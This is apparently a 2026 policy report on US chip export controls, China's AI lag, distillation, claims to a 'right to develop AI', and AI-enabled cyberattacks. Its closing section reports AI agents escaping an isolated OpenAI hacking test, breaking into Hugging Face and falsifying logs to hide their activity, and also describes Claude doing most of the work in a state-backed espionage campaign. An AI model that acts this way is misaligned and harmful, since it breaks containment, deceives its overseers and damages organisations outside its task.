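Several teams have published similar smuggling estimates, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because some of the estimates build on the same work. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved around 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk built on that figure for its own total, and Epoch AI modelled its black-market estimate on the same work. Trade statistics are a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia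 recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of more than $3 billion consistent with smuggling, although customs records can also differ for innocent reasons.

Rental was the bigger leak, and it was generally legal until November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in which China's Tencent got access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. Together those chips have 45 times the computing power that the new remote-access rule allows without a licence. No one outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power China rents overall. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that providers don't publish the figure and, as far as its author knows, don't tell the US government either.

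Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. ChinaTalk plays down the value of rented chips, arguing that the delay in sending data to and from China makes them unsuitable for large training runs. This seems wrong, because chips need fast connections to one another during training, but the engineers who start the run can be on another continent. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

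### Chinese chips and the unwanted H200s

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips this year, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much computing power, because its best chip has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which first shipped in 2022.

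High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production. Half of Huawei's chips this year use slower memory instead, and about 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or had smuggled in. That stock is running out. If Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own supply in 2028 would raise that to about 11%. American and allied controls on chipmaking machines also keep Huawei's foundry from printing circuits as densely as TSMC does.

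These estimates are based on published specifications, and real performance differs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training. But Huawei links far more chips into a single system than Nvidia does, which makes up for some of the weakness of each chip.

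Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers under its looser H200 policy, but by May 2026 none of the chips had shipped, despite China's short supply. After meeting Xi that month, Trump said China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wants to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped without saying why.

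Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not let them in on a large scale, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which relays Reuters. At one H100-equivalent each, they equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year and come close to Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025. Several internet companies had each bought about 10,000 of the chips, and their need for computing power is growing, so the stockpile reflects government policy rather than the weak Chinese demand that news reports sometimes cite.

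Beijing's restrictions now do more than Washington's to keep H200s out of China. The American controls still matter for newer chips such as the B200, and the smuggling of those chips shows that Chinese companies want them. The controls have also greatly reduced China's compute. If Chinese buyers could freely purchase even a tenth of Nvidia's output this year, they would get 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei will make. Beijing might block some of those purchases too, so the figure is an upper bound for that share of the market. The first link in the chain still looks sound, although Chinese companies can get a lot of compute by renting chips, which the new rule tries to prevent.

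### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so both figures are rough measures of China's lag. But a Chinese company may have a better model that it has not released, and models can catch up on a standard test while remaining worse at work that nobody tests.

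The compute gap alone would suggest a much longer lag. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the computing power used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. If training compute were all that mattered, and each country devoted the same share of its chips to its best model, the lag would be

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(4.1)

The UN panel's shares of 75% and 15% give a ratio of five and a lag of about 14 months. The shares since 2022, 72% and 10%, give a lag of about 17 months. The measured lag is at most a third of that on the general estimate and at most half on cyber tasks.

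A fivefold advantage in national compute produces a much smaller lead than the simple formula implies, partly because several companies divide up the United States' chips instead of using them all for one model. Much of that capacity also goes to serving customers. Chinese developers can copy published methods without repeating the experiments that failed, and scarcity has led them to use their chips efficiently.

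Critics of the controls conclude from China's four-month lag that four years of restrictions have failed. Supporters reply that without the controls China might be level or ahead. The lag is consistent with both views because nobody can measure what it would have been without the controls. If China would have been one month behind, the controls account for three of the four months, but if it would have been four months behind anyway, they account for none.

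Comparing China's lag before and after October 2022 doesn't show how much the controls slowed China, because too much else changed. Investment in language models took off around the world a few weeks after the first rule, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A better test would compare the change in China's lag with the change for developers who could buy any chip, such as those in France. If, to use invented figures, China's lag shrank from ten months to four while France's shrank from ten to one, the controls would have set China back about three months. But no other country has anything like China's number of engineers and size of market, so the comparison would always be open to dispute.

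The remote-access rule may provide a cleaner test, because it directly affects the chip supply of Chinese companies that train mainly on rented chips abroad but not of those that train mainly on chips at home. If the first group's new models lose ground to the second group's over the following year or two, a shortage of computing power was holding the first group back. If nothing changes, either computing power matters less than US officials think or the companies have found another way to get it, and researchers would have to check which.

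Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. The remark is more credible because he had little to gain from telling Washington that its policy was working, but he made it before DeepSeek released its best-known models.

A lag also compares only each country's best model, but compute affects how many models a country can build and how many people can use them. The UN panel counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Prices and business models explain some of that difference, but a country whose best model is four months behind on tests could still be several years behind in how much work its AI does.

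### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers (ideally with the reasoning behind them) and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns from worked solutions that took the stronger one a great deal of computing power to find.

In January 2025, DeepSeek used its own models to show how much a smaller model can gain from training on a larger model's answers. It trained a mid-sized model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large R1 model, and the mid-sized model solved about 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same model solved only 47% when trained by trial and error without R1's answers. Training on R1's answers needed little data. At 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples would total 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

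The American complaint is about Chinese companies distilling American models; developers may freely distil their own, and many do. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 the White House announced measures against what it calls distillation attacks, accusing Chinese developers of extracting outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models to train competitors cheaply. American companies forbid this in their terms of use. They can look for accounts that send suspicious volumes of systematic questions, but a careful customer can spread the questions over many accounts, and outsiders have no good way to check how much a finished model's training relied on another company's answers.

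If the accusations are right, chip controls have a gap that customs enforcement cannot close, since a Chinese lab can benefit from American chips by querying a model that runs on them. Part of the short lag would then come from access to American models and have little to do with compute. Stricter controls on accounts might therefore lengthen the lag more than stricter controls on chips would.

Distillation has limits, though. The student needs a good base model, which itself takes a large training run, and it can learn only from an existing teacher that its developers can access. Distillation therefore helps a follower stay close but does little to help it overtake the leader. An American company could also keep its best model private for a few months, but it would lose the revenue the model would have earned in that time.

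### What a lead is worth

One argument for the controls, made in Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, is that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking machines gives democracies a lead, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully without losing the race. Amodei's company competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to benefit from the controls he defends.

The lead over China is useful only if someone uses the time it provides. An American company that pauses for three months to test a model is still ahead of China if the lag is four months, but it may have fallen behind an American competitor that did not pause, and the controls do not address that competition. They could make a government-ordered pause or an agreement among American developers less risky, but so far nobody has used them for a pause or agreement lasting months. A lead of four to seven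 months is also short compared with the time it takes to write a regulation, let alone a treaty.

The other argument, which the US government gives in its rules, is about military use. David Feith argues in a Hudson Institute piece that scale is an advantage in frontier AI, because training larger models, running more experiments and deploying more powerful systems all take vast quantities of chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* likewise treats the controls as aimed at advanced AI rather than at chips as such. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire argues for keeping the controls. He notes that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's best chip of the time to be only 60% as good as the H100, so buying the H200 would be a real gain for China.

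How much the chip controls limit an army depends on what the army wants to do. Guiding a drone or translating intercepted messages takes a modest model and a few chips, which China can make. Running thousands of AI agents that search foreign networks for weaknesses takes far more computing power, so a shortage could hurt there. Carnegie counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. But a government short of chips gives its military first claim on them, so the shortage probably falls more heavily on Chinese companies and consumers than on the armed forces.

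Nobody has shown that the controls have prevented a particular military capability, and public evidence of this would be hard to get. The claim that they have made anyone safer therefore depends on judgements about future AI systems. It is most persuasive to people who expect AI to become decisive within a few years, when a lead of months could matter a great deal, and much less persuasive to those who expect slow progress.

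### What the controls cost

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known advocate of the view that the controls help China build its own chip industry. He argued that if American chips are shut out, Chinese competitors get the market. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, with Huawei at about 50%.

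The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours strict controls, replies that Huawei can't fill the gap because controls on chipmaking machines limit its output. It also argues that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. The stranded H200s support this second argument, since Washington offered the chips and Beijing turned most of them away. A critic can answer that Beijing had learned from four years of changing American rules not to depend on American chips, and that it might have accepted the same offer in 2021. I doubt one episode can settle this point.

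>

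## The claim that every country has a right to develop AI

China objects to the US chip controls on principle as well as on cost. Its diplomats hold that every country has a right to develop AI and that controls like these obstruct that right. Many developing countries make similar claims, although few could afford a frontier data centre even if the US lifted every restriction. Governments mean different things by this right, and only some of those meanings conflict with the chip controls.

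### How China's wording has changed

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) in October 2023, a day after the US Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its chip rules. The initiative proposes that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI", but cites no treaty that already grants such a right. It opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which describes the chip controls without naming the United States. It also calls for open-source AI and assistance to developing countries.

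In 2024 China took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where it needed wording that Western governments would accept. The resulting resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), passed without a vote on 1 July. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports more than 140 co-sponsors. Under the resolution, states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in AI, but the only rights it mentions are human rights and intellectual property rights. It encourages richer countries to transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can decline. It excludes military AI. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which is the closest it comes to criticizing export controls. The 2024 consensus was therefore about help for poorer countries, and no government conceded a right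 to obtain chips from others.

By 2026 Chinese diplomats were talking less about developing AI and more about choosing it. Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, told the Global Dialogue in July that digital sovereignty means a right to "independently choose AI products" without being coerced into taking sides, as Zhang reported for the Chinese news service ECNS. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper that China submitted to a UN body on digital security two weeks later, extends the right to a country's whole path of AI development and warns against "over-securitization". The wording suits a country that now exports AI. Few states can build a frontier model, but all of them have to decide whose models to use, and the United States would prefer that they not choose Chinese ones.

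China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, defended "the legitimate rights of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes" in New York on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The phrase comes from arms control, where treaties that ban a weapon usually protect civilian uses of the same science. China had already used it against export controls in 2021, when it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses. The resolution, which passed on a divided vote, criticised undue restrictions on sales to developing countries.

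### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built an institution around the claim. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Russia, Brazil, Cuba and ten African states, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the number of founders has since reached 38. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first country to do so,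 according to its foreign ministry, as the business outlet Yicai reported.

Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives the fullest account of the organisation's terms. Sytnik advises on Russia's part in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Any state may join the organisation, which deals only with civilian AI. Each member has one vote in its council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. No G7 or EU country has joined.

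Equal votes may not give members equal influence. The headquarters will be in Shanghai, and Sytnik points out that the agreement does not limit how much of the budget one donor may provide. The agreement also creates no permanent scientific body, although the organisation wants to help set technical standards. If the secretariat drafts those standards and depends on Chinese money, it could favour Chinese products even if members' votes are equal.

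So far the organisation promises more training and other assistance than hardware. Sytnik lists 5,000 training places that China has offered to developing countries, regional centres for applying AI, and a weather warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. China's own plan for AI cooperation, published the day after the signing, also includes better access to computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Some members want firmer commitments. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian diplomat called for fair, non-discriminatory and affordable access to computing power and models for all countries, as Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports.

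### India, Brazil and the African governments

Sytnik thinks India has stayed out of WAICO partly because it wants to speak for the developing world itself. Narendra Modi, its prime minister, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governance includes ensuring access for all, especially in countries short of computing power, skills, data and money. India then hosted the next summit. At home, it subsidises the rental of advanced chips for researchers and start-ups.

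India's attitude also stems from an older dispute. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, and it spent decades under restrictions on nuclear and space technology. India therefore dislikes systems that rank countries by trust, even when they mainly target China. The United States had put India in the middle tier of its diffusion rule, which it has now rescinded.

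Brazil is a member of the Chinese project and also has efforts of its own. It chaired BRICS in 2025, when the group's leaders issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro calling for fairer access to AI and for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

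African governments have mostly asked for finance and infrastructure. In Kigali in April 2025, 49 of them backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion African AI fund, financed by public, private and charitable money. Zambia co-hosted a UN meeting on capacity-building with China, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. Chatham House describes an African "AI factory" initiative that develops models in African languages and charges in local currencies. Local pricing protects users from a common problem with foreign cloud services, which charge in dollars and so become more expensive when the local currency falls.

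### A liberty, a claim to supply and a claim to help

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers use the word "right" for several different legal relations. A person has a liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it. A claim is stronger because it puts a duty on someone else. A country's right to develop AI can mean a liberty that others must not obstruct, a claim that others sell it the means to do so, or a claim that others assist it.

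| Reading | What other states must do | Consequence for chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Refrain from stopping a country that builds AI | The United States may refuse to sell, but its pressure on foreign suppliers is open to challenge |
| Supply | Let their companies sell chips and models on equal terms | Most of the controls would have to go |
| Help | Provide poorer countries with training, money or computing power | The controls on China can stay |

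If the right to develop AI is only a liberty, China has no grounds to complain when the United States stops Nvidia from selling to a company in Beijing, since that company remains free to build its own chips or buy them elsewhere. But the foreign direct product rule also stops TSMC, in Taiwan, from making certain chips designed by Chinese companies, so the United States is preventing a sale between two willing parties outside its territory. American officials answer that the factory uses American technology, and that the United States may set conditions on supplying it. The Match Act would intensify this dispute by directly controlling sales by Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking tools.

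If the right to develop AI included a right to be supplied by other countries, export controls would lose their purpose, because governments could no longer choose their customers. China would also have to supply rare earths and its best models to any country that demanded them, including one it was punishing.

Help is the easiest to reconcile with American policy. If a donor gave 500 H100 chips to a university in Lusaka, Zambia's researchers would have far more computing power without any increase for a company in Beijing. American export controls would interfere only where officials feared that the recipient might resell the chips or rent them to a forbidden customer.

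China gains most from a right to supplies such as chips, while most of the poorer countries in its coalition would gain more from assistance. A single agenda item on "the right to develop AI" combines these interests. A chair who wants a result could list assistance separately, as the General Assembly in effect did in 2024. China would probably resist, because the poorer countries' support makes its complaint about chips look like more than a quarrel between two large powers.

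### What the law supports

A country's liberty to develop AI has a sound basis in international law. The UN Charter rests on the sovereign equality of states, and in the 1927 *Lotus* case the Permanent Court of International Justice held that judges cannot presume limits on a state's independence. Because no treaty forbids countries to train AI models, they are free to do so. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied the same reasoning to arms, finding that only rules a state has accepted can limit how heavily it arms itself.

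That judgment, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States over a trade embargo and other matters, counts against the supply reading. The court held that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The embargo was unlawful only because it breached a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. Sovereign equality gives the same legal standing to a state that wants to buy and a state that does not want to sell.

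China has a better argument under trade law. World Trade Organization rules forbid most export bans, and in December 2022 China brought a complaint there against the chip controls. But the rules contain an exception for essential security interests, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to judge them. Since 2019 the WTO has also lacked the judges to hear appeals, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. China's argument doesn't depend on a right to develop AI, since it could make the same argument about export controls on steel.

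The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. This right belongs to individuals, who hold it primarily against their own governments. The covenant also encourages scientific cooperation between countries, but the United States, which signed it in 1977, has never ratified it.

The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development describes development as an inalienable right of every person and all peoples, and it calls on states to cooperate in giving developing countries the means to develop. It supports the case for such help better than any other text, but it is a General Assembly resolution and is not legally binding. It passed by 146 votes to 1, and the United States cast the vote against.

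The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons contain binding promises to share peaceful technology. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention undertake in Article X to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar promise for chemistry. Supplier countries have nevertheless required export licences for much of this trade since 1985, when they began coordinating their controls in the Australia Group. Iran and others have long called this a breach, while the suppliers reply that their licences stop weapons programmes without hindering legitimate trade. Neither side has persuaded the other after four decades, so a similar promise in an AI agreement would be unlikely to end chip controls by itself.

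Neither convention covers chips. A state could not use Article X to claim a chatbot, but it might argue that an AI tool for designing proteins counts as scientific information. This would give the state a treaty-based claim to some of the most sensitive AI models.

### Article IV and the enrichment dispute

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the best-known technology right in arms control, and it includes all three readings. It protects an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which is a liberty. It commits parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, which is close to a right to be supplied. It also requires parties to help where they can, with regard for the needs of developing areas.

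The same treaty grants the right in exchange for duties. States without nuclear weapons promise in Article II never to acquire them, and in Article III they accept inspections to verify that promise. Suppliers may not send them nuclear material unless inspectors can track it. Article IV itself protects only activities that comply with the weapons ban. A country that wants to rely on the right therefore has to let inspectors in.

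Even so, governments disagree about what the right includes. The treaty does not mention uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That isotope makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, typically 3% to 5% of the uranium used in power reactors, and about 90% of the uranium weapons designers prefer. Most of the enrichment work comes in the early stages, when a plant has to process the most material. On the standard formula for enrichment work, uranium at 4% has already had about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90%. A country with a civilian enrichment plant can therefore do most of the work of making bomb material without breaking any promise.

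Iran says that Article IV covers enrichment. The United States has generally denied that the treaty grants a right to enrich, though Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without provoking a crisis. Iran differed from them in having hidden nuclear work from inspectors for years, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its obligations in 2005. In 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching, using powers that override a state's ordinary liberties.

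The 2015 nuclear deal set the legal argument aside. Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67% under close inspection, and neither side had to say whether this was a right or a concession. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond its limits. In June 2025 the agency's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the following day. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, gave up enrichment in 2009 in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States. The treaty's recognition of an "inalienable right" did not prevent the Emirates from bargaining away enrichment or Iran's plants from being bombed.

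AI has no comparable treaty. The Council of Europe opened an AI convention for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and provides for no inspectors. No government has renounced a dangerous kind of AI in return for access to the rest. China's texts begin to set out duties. The 2023 initiative calls for AI to always remain under human control, and the 2026 paper proposes global standards for testing the risk of large models. But China claims the right for every country immediately and leaves the duties to be negotiated later.

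An AI bargain would also lack a measure like the 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment. Inspectors can test a sample of uranium and learn how close it is to weapons grade. The computing power used to train a model is a rough substitute, but a developer can make a harmless model harmful by training it a little further or connecting it to other software. A rule that permits only peaceful AI would need a way to tell which models are peaceful, but people may use the same general-purpose model to write hospital software and to attack a network.

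One arrangement from nuclear governance might transfer more easily. In Kazakhstan, the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel that a country can buy if a supplier cuts it off for political reasons, so the country doesn't need its own enrichment plant. Governments could set up a reserve of computing power on similar terms, open to states that accept testing and report serious incidents. But the host of a data centre can disconnect a user at any moment, whereas fuel stays useful once the buyer has it. The reserve would therefore have to spread its machines over several countries, or guarantee access in a way that no single government could undo.

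### Unequal access as a security problem

According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel concluded that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. That capacity depends on infrastructure, skilled people and competent public services as well as on access. A country can have cheap chatbots on every phone and still have no say in which questions the chatbots won't answer, where they store data or when they stop working.

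Users outside the United States can lose access to American AI models quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government moved to block people living abroad from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds, and Anthropic responded by suspending them worldwide. Tao and Sun (2026) recount the episode, citing Reuters, in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the story, but the facts support its point. A foreign bank or ministry that had built its defences around one of these models would have lost it through a decision its own government had no part in.

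Chatham House describes the resulting choice as between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. An open-weight model on a country's own servers keeps running regardless of what Beijing or Washington decides, which is an advantage in a crisis. The country still needs people who can maintain the model and check it for hidden faults, and the panel found that these skills are unevenly spread.

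Suppliers can also use dependence as leverage. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and became a founder of WAICO in July. Neither agreement forbids joining the other, but Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in Pax Silica. If Washington carries out the threat, a middle-sized country like Kazakhstan will have to give up one source of technology to keep another, which is the kind of side-taking Jia complains about.

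Weak defences in one country can also harm others. In 2022, criminals attacked Costa Rica's government with ransomware, disrupting its tax and customs systems so badly that the president declared a national emergency. Trade with other countries also suffered. AI played no known part in the attack, but small states with weak defences will find it harder to protect their networks if attackers have better AI than they do.

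Governments that suspect safety rules are designed to keep them behind have less reason to sign, which lowers the chance of agreement (a in the formula V = H × r × a × c) on every other issue. In the talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, restrictions on technology transfer are among the disputes holding up the text. Assistance might therefore belong on an agenda partly because of the agreements it makes possible.

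The evidence shows that dependence leaves countries exposed, but nobody has measured how much more secure they would be with more computing power of their own. Concentration also has a security benefit that advocates of the right rarely mention. If only two countries can train the most dangerous models, only those two need to sign an agreement to restrain such models.

### Objections and replies

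One objection is that the right could shield dangerous projects. A government that wanted an AI system for designing pathogens could call it medical research and refuse all questions in the name of sovereignty. There is a precedent in nuclear history. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that was supplied by Canada and used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it described the explosion as peaceful.

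Defenders can answer that the problem was a promise made without adequate inspection. Article IV shows that a treaty can combine a right with inspections, and a country that accepts both is easier to monitor than one that builds in secret because nobody will sell to it. This is a good argument for a future treaty but a much weaker defense of the present texts, which offer the right without any inspectors. WAICO's limitation to civilian AI does not help much, since a deceptive government would lie about whether its use was civilian or military.

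The charge of hypocrisy is easier to document. China has used controls on mineral exports as leverage against the United States, and has also restricted AI exports. In August 2020 it added algorithms that recommend personalised content to its list of controlled technologies. This gave it a say over any sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app that the US government was trying to force into American ownership. Chinese officials can reply that the United States restricted exports first and that China is responding in kind. That may justify particular measures, but by withholding goods as a bargaining tool, China has accepted that countries may choose whom they sell to.

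China's conduct mainly discredits the reading that the right obliges countries to supply what others need to develop AI, since China evidently does not apply that reading to itself. A Zambian university needs trained engineers whether or not China exports gallium. Chinese companies do, however, give away much of their technology as open-weight models, which their leading American competitors do not do with their best models.

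The objection that most deserves donors' attention is that more AI may not benefit the poor. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, a research group, criticise the UN's assumption that greater access to AI is desirable in itself. They say this assumption hides the question of who profits and discourages people from asking whether AI works at all in development projects.

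A thousand H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and the rest of the server, use some 12 million kilowatt-hours a year. That would supply 80,000 people in a country where the average person uses 150 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly the level in Nigeria. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, according to Tanner and colleagues, and a data centre in the capital does nothing for them unless someone also builds the network. A government that claims the right to develop AI may also misuse the technology. Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, fears that WAICO will spread China's methods of political control along with its models.

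One reply is that governments and researchers in poor countries are asking for the technology themselves, and outsiders who already have it are badly placed to tell them they don't need it. This is somewhat persuasive, though a ministry's request is poor evidence of what its citizens want. The other reply is that people can benefit from AI without using it. A weather model that predicts a flood two days ahead can save a farmer who hears the warning on the radio, and running one takes a small fraction of the computing power that a chatbot company needs. This kind of help is also hard to turn into a weapon, and the US government could provide it without selling chips to China.

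## Cyberattacks and AI systems that act outside their limits

In 2024 the best AI models could barely complete hacking exercises meant for beginners, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Break-ins by AI and loss of control were still mostly forecasts, so many agendas ranked both below biological and nuclear weapons. By the end of 2026 both had happened across borders. Spies and criminals had used AI to break into organisations, and AI agents had entered company and government systems without anyone telling them to.

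A cyberattack and an AI agent acting outside its limits can look identical to the victim, but they have different causes and remedies. Governments can try to deter or arrest a person who directs an AI system to attack. When an agent goes beyond its task, nobody chose the victim, and prevention depends mainly on the company running the agent.

### Attacks that people directed

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its model Claude against about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group. It confirms only a handful of successful break-ins and does not give the evidence outsiders would need to check the attribution.

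Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check everything.

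The hackers relied mostly on widely available security tools, so AI gave them labour more than new methods. Later cases fit this pattern. In November 2026 Google reported finding a system that criminals had built to attack computers before their owners installed security updates, along with data stolen from victims. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers were mostly still going after known weaknesses, "just with much greater speed and scale". Google did not say how many organisations the system had breached. The same month, the security company CloudSek reported that hackers linked to Kazakhstan had used AI agents to steal more than 2,000 documents from state bodies in Tajikistan, according to Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, which cites Reuters. If CloudSek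 is right, great powers are no longer the only ones able to spy in this way.

AISI's tests give a better idea of what the models can do unaided. The institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version did so in 6 of 10, but with ten attempts each, the difference could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a stronger sign of progress because no model had completed it before.

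Both simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-run organisation. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The results may be more worrying for small hospitals and town halls, many of which lack good defences, than for a large bank.

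AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. Its February 2026 estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. The estimates rest on a small number of models, and only six of the test tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Open-weight models trail the leading models on cyber tasks by only four to seven months, so by about the end of the year, models that nobody can monitor should be able to do what Mythos Preview could do in May.

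### Intrusions that nobody ordered

The Hugging Face breach began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and put them in an environment it believed was isolated. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA, which cites Reuters.

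On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had told the police but did not know whose AI system was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible and had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", which was to find the answers to the test.

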